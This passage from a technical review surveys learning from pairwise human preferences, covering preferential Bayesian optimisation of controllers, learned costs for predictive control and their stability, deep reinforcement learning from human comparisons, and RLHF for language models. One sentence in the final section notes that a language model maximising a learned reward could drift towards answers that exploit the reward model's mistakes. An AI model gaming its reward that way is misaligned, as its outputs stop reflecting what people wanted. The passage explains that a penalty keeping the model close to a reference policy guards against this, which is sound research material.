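Suppose the best settings so far have an estimated quality of 1. A close neighbour also has an estimate of 1, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because neighbours tend to be good or bad together. The expected maximum for this pair is 1.04. A distant combination has an estimate of 0.5, but its difference from the best settings has a standard deviation of 1, so the expected maximum for that pair is 1.20. EUBO therefore picks the distant combination. It explores without a separate term like $z$, because greater uncertainty about the difference raises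 the expected maximum.

Bemporad and Piga found that GLISp came as close to the optimum as preferential Bayesian optimisation, and sometimes closer, with less computation. Stenger and colleagues knew of no comparison with recent versions of preferential Bayesian optimisation, but Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) had compared GLISp with one, EUBO, in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*. With the same number of experiments and five trials each, the two methods performed about equally well. The choice between them probably matters less than what other information the engineer can give the computer.

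### Reporting crashes

One such piece of information is that an experiment failed. An ordinary search treats a drone crash as just one lost comparison, and may soon try similar settings. CrashPBO, a method by Menn and colleagues, lets the user report a crash as well as a preference. For each crash, the computer adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed settings lose to every combination that has not crashed. After 20 experiments with four crashes, there are 64 of these extra comparisons. Unlike C-GLISp, CrashPBO needs no second surrogate. Users can also report a crash when the machine is unharmed but they strongly dislike what it did.

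The researchers first tested this on artificial functions with one to eight settings, where about half of all combinations counted as crashes. When each new experiment was compared with the best one so far, crash reports cut the average number of crashes per experiment from 0.30 to 0.11, and the final settings were slightly better. When each comparison used two new experiments, the average fell less, from 0.18 to 0.12. CrashPBO also did about as well as a standard search that received a noisy numerical value for every experiment, so relying on comparisons need not make the search much worse. A method designed to avoid unsafe experiments altogether explored so little that, even under ideal conditions, it did no better than random search.

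Menn and colleagues then tuned three real machines:

| Machine | Settings | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter doing a backflip | 2 | 15 for each of three users | Each user ended with a different flip: small, round or fast |
| Pendulum that must swing itself upright | 3 | 20 for each method | 4 failed swings, against 8 without crash reports and 9 with random settings |
| Self-balancing unicycle robot | 4 | 20 for each of two tasks | 15 decisions in each task, with 4 and 3 crashes |

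The quadcopter trials are good evidence that it is useful to ask people for their preferences. All three users started from the same settings but wanted different things, so no single formula would have suited all of them. A crashed flip took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one, so avoiding crashes is worthwhile even when nothing breaks. The pendulum result is weaker evidence, because each method had only one run and chance could easily produce the difference between 4 and 8.

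### Driving styles

Theiner, Hirt and colleagues tuned an automated car's planner to suit its passenger. The planner is a predictive controller with five adjustable weights, on speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration and two kinds of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They report that, in their scenario, ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation needed an impractical number of experiments to tune more than three settings.

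They addressed this by starting the search with artificial comparisons. They recorded 22 laps of a test track in five driving styles and used four of the styles to build a *virtual* decision-maker, which prefers whichever simulated lap looks more like human driving. Five values for each weight give 3,125 combinations and more than 4.8 million pairs. They kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences and added them to the data before the first real comparison. They also assumed a larger error in the artificial answers so that the passenger's answers would count for more.

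The fifth driving style served as a simulated passenger. In one run, the ordinary search needed about 60 comparisons (120 experiments) to get as close to the best possible style as the informed search did with its first pair. The informed search also did better across all ten trials, five with each method, and tried fewer styles that a passenger would find unpleasant. But the virtual decision-maker and the simulated passenger judged laps by the same rule, differing only in the recordings it was based on, whereas a real passenger may well want something that no recorded driver did.

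Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, went further and gave the computer numbers in place of artificial answers. The computer first runs 100 simulations and fits a Gaussian process $g$ to a numerical measure of how human the driving looks. It then models the passenger's taste as

$$f(\theta)=g(\theta)+\delta(\theta),$$

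where $\delta$ is now a second Gaussian process that it learns from comparisons. The passenger's answers only have to correct the numerical measure, which is a smaller job than building a score from nothing. With the same five weights, a search that used comparisons alone needed 10 to 15 pairs, or 20 to 30 experiments, to reach the point where the combined method stood before its first comparison. The passenger was again a simulation.

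The comparison-only search seems to have caught up much faster here than in the earlier study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each is measured against a different head start. The later study also approximated the Gaussian process more carefully and judged the settings the model recommended instead of those it had tried. Still, the limit of three settings is probably due as much to the algorithm and the task as to the approach.

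### Prostheses and exoskeletons

Artificial legs suit this approach because only the wearer can judge comfort, and a person walking with one is hard to simulate. Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, tested it on seven healthy people who wore a powered prosthesis through a modified knee brace. They tuned three settings, which were the strengths of virtual muscles in the knee controller. In each comparison, the person walked on a treadmill for ten seconds with each of two combinations of settings, then chose between them. After 50 comparisons, or about 17 minutes of walking, the computer recommended its best settings.

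Each person did this with three methods of choosing pairs, then rated the recommended settings from 1 to 5. The researchers' own method, which chooses the pair whose answer would reveal most about where the optimum lies, received a mean rating of 4.0, compared with 3.5 for pairs spread randomly over the range and 3.1 for expected improvement, a popular acquisition function for numerical data. Thatte and colleagues suggest that expected improvement did badly because it doesn't account for noise in people's answers and often pairs nearly identical settings.

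Choosing pairs at random led to the same median rating, 4, as the best method, so much of the benefit seems to come from fitting a surrogate to the answers, regardless of how the computer chooses the pairs. A poorly chosen acquisition function can do worse than choosing pairs at random. The trial was small, though, and none of the participants was an amputee.

### More settings, other controllers

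The main limit is the number of settings. With five values for each, there are 125 combinations of three settings, 3,125 of five and almost 10 million of ten. In simulations with five settings, Thatte and colleagues found no significant advantage over choosing pairs at random. The problem remains with numerical feedback. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that tuned real hardware by Bayesian optimisation, mostly from numerical measurements, and the vast majority of those papers adjusted fewer than ten settings.

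Some methods search only part of the space at a time. One of them, LineCoSpar, has tuned exoskeleton gaits and handles up to six settings. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, object that such methods assume a person's preferences vary in only a few directions, which may be false. They propose staying near the best settings found so far and improving them gradually. One version searches within a box around those settings and adjusts the box's size as it goes. Another chooses comparisons that show which direction improves the settings, then takes a step that way. In simulations with many settings and steep optima, these local searches ran far fewer experiments on poor settings than global searches did. Global searches remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer settings. A local search can stop at a mediocre optimum if it starts in the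 wrong place, so it is most useful to an engineer who already has a reasonable controller.

The answers collected for one controller are also of little use for tuning another. The surrogate for the reactor is a function of a control step, a horizon and a weight, so it can't help tune a controller without a horizon. Even a small change to the machine may require a new search. When Menn and colleagues attached a 5-gram mass to their pendulum, they ran all 20 experiments again.

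Shao, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Coactive Preference-Guided Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, partly separate the user's preferences from the controller settings. They tune a predictive controller for a plasma jet, a device that treats skin and other surfaces with ionised gas. One set of Gaussian processes predicts outcomes, such as treatment time and overheating, from the settings. Another learns from comparisons how much the user values each combination of outcomes. The user can also describe an outcome that would be better than both options. Because treatment time means the same thing for any controller, this second model could in principle be reused with a different one. But an engineer has to decide in advance which outcomes to measure, which limits what the comparisons can be based on.

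## Learning the cost that a predictive controller minimises

Krupa and colleagues fit the score to trajectories instead of to a controller's settings. The score rates the system's behaviour, whichever controller produced it, so the engineer can use it directly as a predictive controller's cost.

### Putting the score into the controller

The engineer still writes the model $f$ and the constraints, and the comparisons supply only the cost $J_\theta$. At each time step, the controller measures the state $x(t)$ and solves

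$$\min_{x,u}\; J_{\theta}(x_0,\dots,x_N,u_0,\dots,u_{N-1})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(t),\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad (x_k,u_k)\in\mathcal Z,\quad x_N\in\mathcal X_N.$$

Here $\mathcal Z$ is the set of permitted state-input pairs, and $\mathcal X_N$ is an optional *terminal set* in which the plan must end. Whether the expert would like the resulting plans depends on how well the cost fits and whether the compared trajectories were varied enough.

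In the example above, the answers of an imperfect judge led to the weights $q=5.68$ and $r=2.03$. A controller that plans two steps ahead with these weights removes 78 per cent of the speed error in the first step. Suppose the engineer later limits the magnitude of the input to 0.5. From an error of 1, the controller now applies $-0.5$ and then $-0.39$, and the judge doesn't have to answer any new questions. If the engineer had instead tuned the controller by searching over settings, the new limit would probably require new experiments.

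The approach also lets the expert compare recordings that already exist, and each recording can appear in many pairs. Fifty runs make 1,225 pairs, whereas a GLISp search gets 49 comparisons out of 50 experiments. Because the computer has the formula for the cost, the cost can have more parameters than a search over settings can usually handle. Hard limits remain constraints, so if the model is accurate, even a badly fitted cost can't make the controller plan to overheat a reactor.

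Krupa and colleagues also allow the cost to depend on only part of the trajectory, such as the outputs and inputs. Alternatively, the cost can include the target as a variable, so that one fitted cost could serve several targets.

### Earlier work with robots

Robotics researchers had learned costs from comparisons before. Gritsenko and Berenson (2014), in *Learning Cost Functions For Motion Planning From Human Preferences*, had a person compare simulated motions of a two-armed robot taking a wheel off a car. The computer used the answers to rank 32 motions and divide them into four classes of quality. A decision tree then predicted the class from the distance to obstacles and the length of the wheel's path. It was right for 69 per cent of motions left out of the fit, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and eight of its ten mistakes were off by one class. The researchers did not plan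 new motions with the learned cost. A thesis that continued this work, *Learning From Demonstrations in Changing Environments* (2015), found that non-linear combinations of such features matched an expert's preferences better than weighted sums did.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studied simulated driving. The computer constructed new pairs of trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, choosing pairs for which a person's answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. It found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their pairs or did not construct new ones. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) also asked people which feature of the driving mattered to them, which brought the learned reward closer to their preferences.

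The clearest evidence from human judges comes from Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, who wanted a robot arm to look happy, sad or hesitant while it carried, placed or handed over an object. They added a learned style cost to an ordinary task cost:

$$C(x)=C_{\text{style}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{t}\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2.$$

The sum favours short, smooth motions, and constraints ensure that the arm reaches its goal without colliding with anything. In each comparison, a person picked the motion that better expressed the style. One version of the style cost was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as the height of the gripper, and another was a small neural network. Fitting each version required only 15 or 16 labels per style.

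Sixty people then rated motions for starts and goals that had not appeared in training, and another 30 tried to tell the styles apart. Both learned costs clearly did better than the task cost alone, and they did not differ significantly from each other overall. When people had to choose one motion, they favoured those from the hand-designed features for happy and sad, and those from the network for hesitant. So a planner can use very few human answers to produce behaviour that people recognise as intended, at least when the style is simple. However, the planner computed each motion once and the arm then carried it out, whereas a predictive controller replans at every step.

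### Three masses on springs

Krupa and colleagues tested that case in simulation. Springs connect three objects, and the controller pushes on the outer two to bring all three to rest at their target positions. The state consists of three positions and three velocities, so a quadratic cost has 24 adjustable numbers in $Q$ and $R$.

The training data came from 50 runs with random starting states. Each run was controlled by a linear-quadratic regulator with random weights, which minimises a quadratic cost over an unlimited horizon but does not account for constraints. Instead of an expert, a formula was used to label as preferred whichever run had the lower quadratic cost over ten steps, with weights of 40 on each position, 5 on each velocity and 0.2 on each force. The learning program was given the quadratic form of the cost but not the weights.

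The researchers put each fitted cost into a predictive controller with a ten-step horizon and ran the controller for 30 steps from each of 200 random starts. They scored each run with the formula's true weights. The costs in the table below are scaled so that 1 is the average for a controller that uses those weights. Held-out accuracy is the share of 500 test comparisons that the fitted cost predicts correctly.

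| Comparisons used | Held-out accuracy | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.833 | 10.53 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.355 | 5.49 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.108 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.230 | 5.19 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.043 | 4.54 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.013 | 4.40 |

Fitting the weights to 20 comparisons removed more than half of the extra cost that random weights incurred, and fitting them to 1,000 removed nearly all of it. Each fit took less than two seconds on a laptop. The fitted matrices were often very different from the true ones, with large off-diagonal entries where the true ones had zeros. This matters little to an engineer who wants a good controller, but it means the weights are not a reliable description of what the expert values.

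The small numbers of comparisons are misleading, though. For each row, the researchers fitted the cost 20 times from different starting guesses and kept the fit with the highest accuracy on the test set, so the reported accuracy is somewhat optimistic. More importantly, an engineer copying the procedure with 20 training comparisons would need another 500 labelled pairs to choose the best fit. The formula's labels also contained no errors, and its criterion had exactly the form that the program was fitting, so this is about the easiest case possible.

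Even random weights predicted 82.6 per cent of the answers, probably because the researchers did not yet pair runs by starting state, so many comparisons were easy.

Higher accuracy did not always mean better control. Going from 60 to 100 comparisons raised the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or one test pair, but also raised the average cost from 1.108 to 1.230. The toy car shows how this can happen. Its two noiseless labels allow any $q/r$ between 2 and 6, so all these ratios have perfect accuracy on them, but a controller planning two steps ahead removes 73 per cent of the error in the first step if the ratio is 2 and 87 per cent if it is 6. The test pairs also came from regulators with random weights, while the predictive controller searches for the plan with the lowest cost, which may be unlike anything in those pairs.

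### A criterion that a quadratic cost cannot match

In the second experiment, the formula ranked the two runs by *settling time*, the number of steps until the objects are close to their targets and stay there. The run with the shorter time ranked higher, and ties went to the run with the smaller peak force. The learned cost was still quadratic, but its horizon was now 15 steps, and the researchers removed the limits on the forces. They also repeated the test without the rule for ties.

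| Comparisons used | Held-out accuracy | Median settling time | Average peak force | Median settling time, no rule for ties | Average peak force, no rule for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83.2% | 10 | 0.52 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 16 | 0.51 | 10 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 | 3.21 | 7 | 3.06 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 9 | 2.38 | 5 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 | 2.38 | 5 | 6.38 |

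With 20 comparisons, the fitted cost predicted the answers better than random weights did, but the controller was much slower, and at least one run had not settled after 30 steps. With 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time fell to 8 steps, but the peak force was more than four times that with random weights. The fitted cost also mispredicted about 5 per cent of its own training labels, so the quadratic form probably could not express the criterion fully.

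The 50 runs that supplied the comparisons had a median settling time of 6 steps. With the rule for ties, the learned controller never settled as quickly as those runs. Without the rule, it settled faster than they did once it had learned from 400 comparisons, by using far more force. A quadratic cost can therefore approximate a different kind of criterion, but the engineer should judge the learned cost by how the closed loop behaves rather than by its accuracy on recorded pairs.

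### Choosing which pairs to label

An expert who has to study two recordings for every answer may not be willing to give hundreds. El Hasnaouy and colleagues therefore let the computer choose each pair using the cost fitted so far, an approach called *active learning*.

One of their two strategies picks from a pool of recorded pairs. It first measures how uncertain the current cost is about a pair:

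$$U(A,B)=0.5-\big|P(A\succ B)-0.5\big|.$$

This measure of uncertainty is largest when the predicted probability is 0.5. Used alone, it tends to select nearly identical runs, because their predicted probability is always close to 0.5, but comparing them provides little information. The researchers therefore multiply it by a measure of diversity, which is the distance between the two runs plus the distance from this pair to the most similar pair that already has a label. Suppose two almost identical runs have a predicted probability of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.1, and two very different runs have a probability of 0.7 and a diversity of 2. Their scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the computer selects the very different runs for comparison.

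The other strategy creates new runs. The computer picks a starting state far from those already used, then runs the system from there twice, once with the current learned controller and once with a controller drawn at random from a collection. After the expert compares the two runs, the computer refits the cost and adds the updated controller to the collection. Later comparisons therefore include behaviour that the learned controller produces, which recordings from other controllers may not contain.

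El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested both strategies on the three masses with the settling-time criterion, a stricter settling threshold and limits on the forces. They began with 20 labelled pairs from ten controllers with random weights, then used each strategy to add 20 more. For comparison, they fitted a cost to 300 pairs, made up of the first 20 and a pool of 280.

| Cost fitted to | Average settling time | Longest settling time | Starts where the formula preferred it to the 300-pair controller |
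|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| 40 pairs, chosen from the pool | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| 40 pairs, half from new runs | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

Both strategies roughly matched the larger dataset and did better than 40 pairs chosen at random. The controller that learned from new runs was a little slower on average, and in 61 of its 98 wins, it tied on settling time and won because its peak force was smaller.

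The method would need more than 40 expert judgements in practice, though probably still well below 300. After each new label, the researchers fitted the cost twice and kept the version whose longest settling time over ten test starts was shorter. They used the hidden criterion to make this choice, and acknowledge that in a real application the expert would have to compare the two controllers. That would add 20 judgements, each of which may involve watching several runs.

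A more serious doubt is whether people can answer the most informative questions. A formula can tell apart two runs whose settling times differ by one step as easily as any other pair, but a person may not be able to. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that questions chosen only to reduce the computer's uncertainty may be very hard for a person, and argues for weighing the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to give one. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats ambiguous comparisons as inherently unreliable and looks for informative questions that people can answer with confidence. The diversity term helps by ruling out nearly identical runs, but two very different runs can be just as hard to choose between if one is fast and the other gentle.

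The strategy of creating new runs can also get stuck, because it has no mechanism for trying behaviour unlike that of its existing controllers. Zhou and Dragan had a similar problem with their robot arm. The best motions under the current cost all looked alike, so they added small, smooth random changes. Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, extend the classification method to several decision-makers with conflicting aims. They reward exploration heavily at first and less as the answers accumulate. They also divide the difference in cost by a measure of how far apart the two options are. Otherwise, a firm preference between two nearly identical options would force the fitted cost to change very steeply between them.

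### Keeping the closed loop stable

A closed loop is *stable* at a target if the system stays near the target after a small disturbance, and *asymptotically stable* if it also returns to it. Krupa and colleagues warn that their controller does not guarantee stability for an arbitrary learned cost. The labels record only which of two runs was better, so a learned cost can be consistent with every label and still drive the system away from its target.

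This can happen even with the toy car, whose weight $r$ turned negative after five gradient steps on a single label. By the twelfth step, $q=2.14$ and $r=-1.28$, and the computer assigns a probability of 0.76 to the correct label. A controller that plans one step ahead with these weights makes each correction about two and a half times as large as the error. An error of 1 becomes $-1.5$, then 2.2, then $-3.3$, and keeps growing until the car reaches its physical limits.

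Krupa and colleagues require positive weights, which prevents this failure, but the controller can still fail to stabilise the system if its horizon is too short. One example is the system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ with $q=1$ and $r=9$, whose error doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. If the controller plans one step ahead, the penalty on control effort keeps its corrections too small, and the error grows by 80 per cent per step. With a two-step horizon it grows by 32 per cent. With three steps, the controller takes enough of the later growth into account, and the error shrinks by 19 per cent per step.

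The usual proof of stability treats the lowest cost that the controller can achieve from a state, $V(x)$, as a measure of how far the system is from its target. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, describe conditions under which this measure keeps falling. The cost of a single step, $\ell(x,u)$, must be zero at the target and grow with distance from it. In addition, each step must satisfy

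$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\le-\alpha\,\ell(x_t,u_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

A long enough horizon makes the controlled system stable at the target if the system can reach the target from nearby states at a low enough cost. A neural network that scores whole trajectories may not satisfy any of the conditions for stability. Its cost need not be a sum over steps, and its minimum may lie away from the target, in which case even a perfect optimiser takes the system to the wrong place.

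A quadratic cost with positive definite $Q$ and $R$ meets the condition on $\ell$. The horizon still needs checking, and the length that is sufficient depends on the weights. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) calculates sufficient horizons for a chain of masses, springs and dampers under different weights, one choice of which gives 31 steps. An engineer who refits the weights after new comparisons may therefore need a different horizon. For some non-linear systems, no finite horizon is long enough with a quadratic cost, according to *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023).

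The common alternative is to add a terminal cost and a terminal set. In the doubling system, the lowest possible cost of controlling an error of 1 for ever is 28.3. If the controller weights the last predicted squared error by 28.3 instead of 1, even a one-step plan cuts the error by about half at every step. However, a terminal set prevents the controller from starting in states that cannot reach the set within the horizon, as *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) points out.

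Neither group used a terminal set in its experiments. El Hasnaouy and colleagues include a terminal weight $P$, but they fit it to the labels along with $Q$ and $R$, so nothing ensures that it is large enough. For a linear system, an engineer could instead calculate $P$ from the fitted $Q$ and $R$ by standard methods. The controller would then minimise a slightly different cost from the one fitted to the labels, but the guarantee seems worth the difference, since labels on ten-step runs contain little information about what happens after ten steps. Perez and colleagues offer another option, which may suit costs that change often. They give extra weight to the last part of a longer horizon, so the engineer does not have to design a terminal cost or set, and the region of guaranteed stability grows with the weight.

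Convex costs are more flexible than quadratic ones but more restricted than arbitrary neural networks. Krupa and colleagues suggest input-convex neural networks, whose output is a convex function of the trajectory. With a linear model and convex constraints, the optimiser can then find the global minimum instead of stopping at a local one. Convexity does not guarantee that this minimum is at the target, so the engineer has to ensure that separately.

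For a more flexible network, the engineer can check stability during learning. *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control* (Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2024) uses a neural network in the cost of each step and tunes it by Bayesian optimisation, with numerical measurements of closed-loop performance instead of comparisons. The search also models how close each set of parameters is to violating a stability condition, and avoids sets that might violate it. The stability guarantee is probabilistic and requires some parameters already known to be safe. In principle, preference labels could replace the performance measurements without changing the stability check.

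Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, obtain a stability guarantee from comparisons without learning a cost for a predictive controller. Their controller adds a small random signal to its input, the user compares two consecutive time steps, and the controller uses the answer to estimate which way to adjust. Under mild assumptions, it converges to what the user likes best without destabilising the system, but the user has to keep answering while the system runs.

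## Learning a reward to train a policy

Deep reinforcement learning cannot rely on a user to keep answering throughout training, because its policies need more experience than anyone could watch. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each policy trained for 50 million time steps, or about 900 hours of play at the speed shown to people. A computer produced this play in about a day, which cost about $25. Five thousand human judgements took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

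The method is useful because simulated experience is easier to obtain than human attention. In the Atari runs, people saw only about half of one per cent of what the policy did, because a reward model was used in place of their judgements. The method also requires less preparation than predictive control. The engineer needs an environment for the policy to practise in, usually a simulator, but doesn't need a model for planning or a list of relevant features. The policy can work directly from images, and the goal can be anything that a person can recognise in a short clip.

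Two studies from 2012 had already trained policies from comparisons, with simulated experts and much smaller problems. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) compared each new run with the best one so far. Earlier experiments had suggested that a score is hard to learn as a function of a policy's parameters, because a tiny change in a neural network can send a robot left instead of right at an obstacle. *APRIL* therefore scored the robot's behaviour, using a weighted sum of the time a run spent in each of several typical situations. About 15 comparisons were enough to match a method that began with an expert demonstration, both in driving an underpowered car up a hill and in choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) compared short runs that began in the same state.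 On the hill problem, 50 well-chosen questions were as useful as 500 random ones, but on two of the four problems tested, the choice of questions made little difference.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks that learn without hand-designed features. One network is the policy and another is the reward model, and three processes run at the same time:

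1. The policy acts in the simulator. The reward model gives every step a reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
2. The computer cuts clips of one to two seconds from these runs and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The computer refits the reward model to the person's answers and passes the new version to the first process.

The clips are short so that people can judge them quickly. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and others, whose earlier work used whole trajectories, but needed less than ten times as much human time.

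To train the policy, they used *policy gradient* methods, which change the policy's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The *advantage* $A_t$ is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually collects from that situation. Suppose the toy car's policy has one parameter, and the sigmoid of that parameter is the probability of pressing the throttle, currently 0.5. If pressing the throttle brings one unit more reward than usual, a gradient step of size 1 raises the probability to 0.62. If it brings one unit less, the probability falls to 0.38.

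The researchers chose these methods because they work well when the reward changes during training. They also gave the robot policies a larger than usual bonus for varied actions, since a policy that keeps repeating the same behavior may not try the actions that would reveal a change in the reward.

The person answers most often at the beginning. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons show an untrained policy moving roughly at random. The rate of comparisons then falls to half its initial value after two million steps. This schedule makes the reward model usable early on, while still providing labels for behaviour the policy learns later.

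### Asking where the networks disagree

The reward model is an *ensemble* of three networks. Each one trains on a different random sample of the answers, and the reward is the average of their rescaled outputs. To choose questions, the computer draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs. Each network predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the computer keeps the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

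Measuring how much the three networks disagree distinguishes two cases that a single network can't. Suppose the networks give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair of clips, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. Both average 0.5. In the first case, the networks agree that the clips are about equally good, so an answer would probably change them little. In the second, at least one network is badly wrong. Two identical clips never cause disagreement, so the computer avoids them without the separate measure of diversity that El Hasnaouy and colleagues needed.

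### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the main experiments, the researchers did not give the computer the true reward and used it only to measure the results. They also blanked out the score on the Atari screens. Most of the people who compared clips were contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer.

The first test used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward by conventional reinforcement learning. Human comparisons were typically at least half as efficient as comparisons computed from the true reward, and on some tasks they were equally efficient. With 1,400 computed comparisons, the policies did slightly better than conventional training. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is easier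 to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

The second test used seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The results were more mixed:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Computed answers matched or came close to conventional training, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Computed answers eventually came close, but learning was slower; with human answers, the policy never passed Q*bert's first level |
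| Space Invaders, Breakout | Computed answers led to large improvements but never matched conventional training |
| Enduro | Human answers beat conventional training, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car |

In most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of computed answers or slightly worse, and often no better than a set of computed answers 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to mistakes, differences between contractors and the uneven pace at which they worked. Short clips of Q*bert may also have been too confusing to judge.

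These tests are good evidence that the learning procedure works, but weaker evidence that it can capture a judgement nobody can write down. The contractors had fairly exact instructions. For a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which its centre was higher. An engineer could easily turn that into a formula. On the four-legged robot task, human answers did much better than computed ones, apparently because the researchers told the contractors to put standing upright first, so the advantage seems to have come from the instructions rather than from anything the contractors knew.

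The backflip is closer to the intended use. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. No existing reward described these behaviours, so people had to judge the results by eye.

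Krupa and colleagues fitted 24 parameters to between 20 and 1,000 comparisons, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues labelled as few as 40 pairs. Christiano and colleagues used 700 to 5,500 comparisons to fit networks with more than 4,000 parameters for the robots and more than 60,000 for the Atari games. The deep reinforcement learning study therefore had far fewer labels per parameter, so its reward models depended more on regularisation and on the networks' tendency to give similar situations similar rewards. But its main results include answers from people, while a formula supplied all the labels in the two control studies.

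### Which parts of the method matter

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using computed answers. Choosing questions by disagreement was unreliable, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. They describe it as a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. Together with the mixed results of Wilson and colleagues, this suggests that selecting questions carefully helps mainly when nearly all random pairs are uninformative. On the hill problem, for instance, random questions tended to show two runs that were hard to tell apart.

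The researchers had adopted the ensemble because it helped in early experiments. Choosing questions by disagreement requires more than one network, so the version without an ensemble also had to use random questions. It is therefore fairer to compare that version with an ensemble that also receives random questions than with the full method.

On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from comparisons of clips, and would have needed significantly more of them to match the results. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for clips just past that point, where people spend most of their time judging the behaviour instead of working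 out what is happening.

They also replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Rewards in the robot tasks varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison requires only the order of the two clips. In the Atari tests, the researchers had limited each reward to a small range, which removed most of this difficulty.

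A further ablation, which used only labels from the start of training, sometimes produced bizarre behaviour.

### From clips to whole answers

Engineers use the same method to train language models, where the behaviour is the answers the model writes. The standard pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, begins with a model that has already learned to predict text. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people, which gives them the reference policy. They then collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

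In one comparison from their survey, two models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred this answer. The reward model receives both answers and the label, but no explanation of the choice. The person may have cared about the name, the advice or both, and only other comparisons can help show which.

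The reward model takes the prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Because it scores the whole answer at once, it is closer to the trajectory costs of Krupa and colleagues than to the robots' reward models, which score every step. It is also far larger than either. In a typical model with seven billion parameters, the final layer alone has 4,096 weights, and engineers usually train the layers below it as well.

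If the language model simply maximised this number, it could drift towards strange answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

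The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, an ordinary one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 2, and the reference policy gives the better one 10 per cent of the time. The best policy gives the better answer 23 per cent of the time with $\tau=2$, 45 per cent with $\tau=1$ and 86 per cent with $\tau=0.5$. An answer that the reference policy would never give has a probability of zero whatever its reward, so the training mostly shifts probability between answers that the model could already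 produce.

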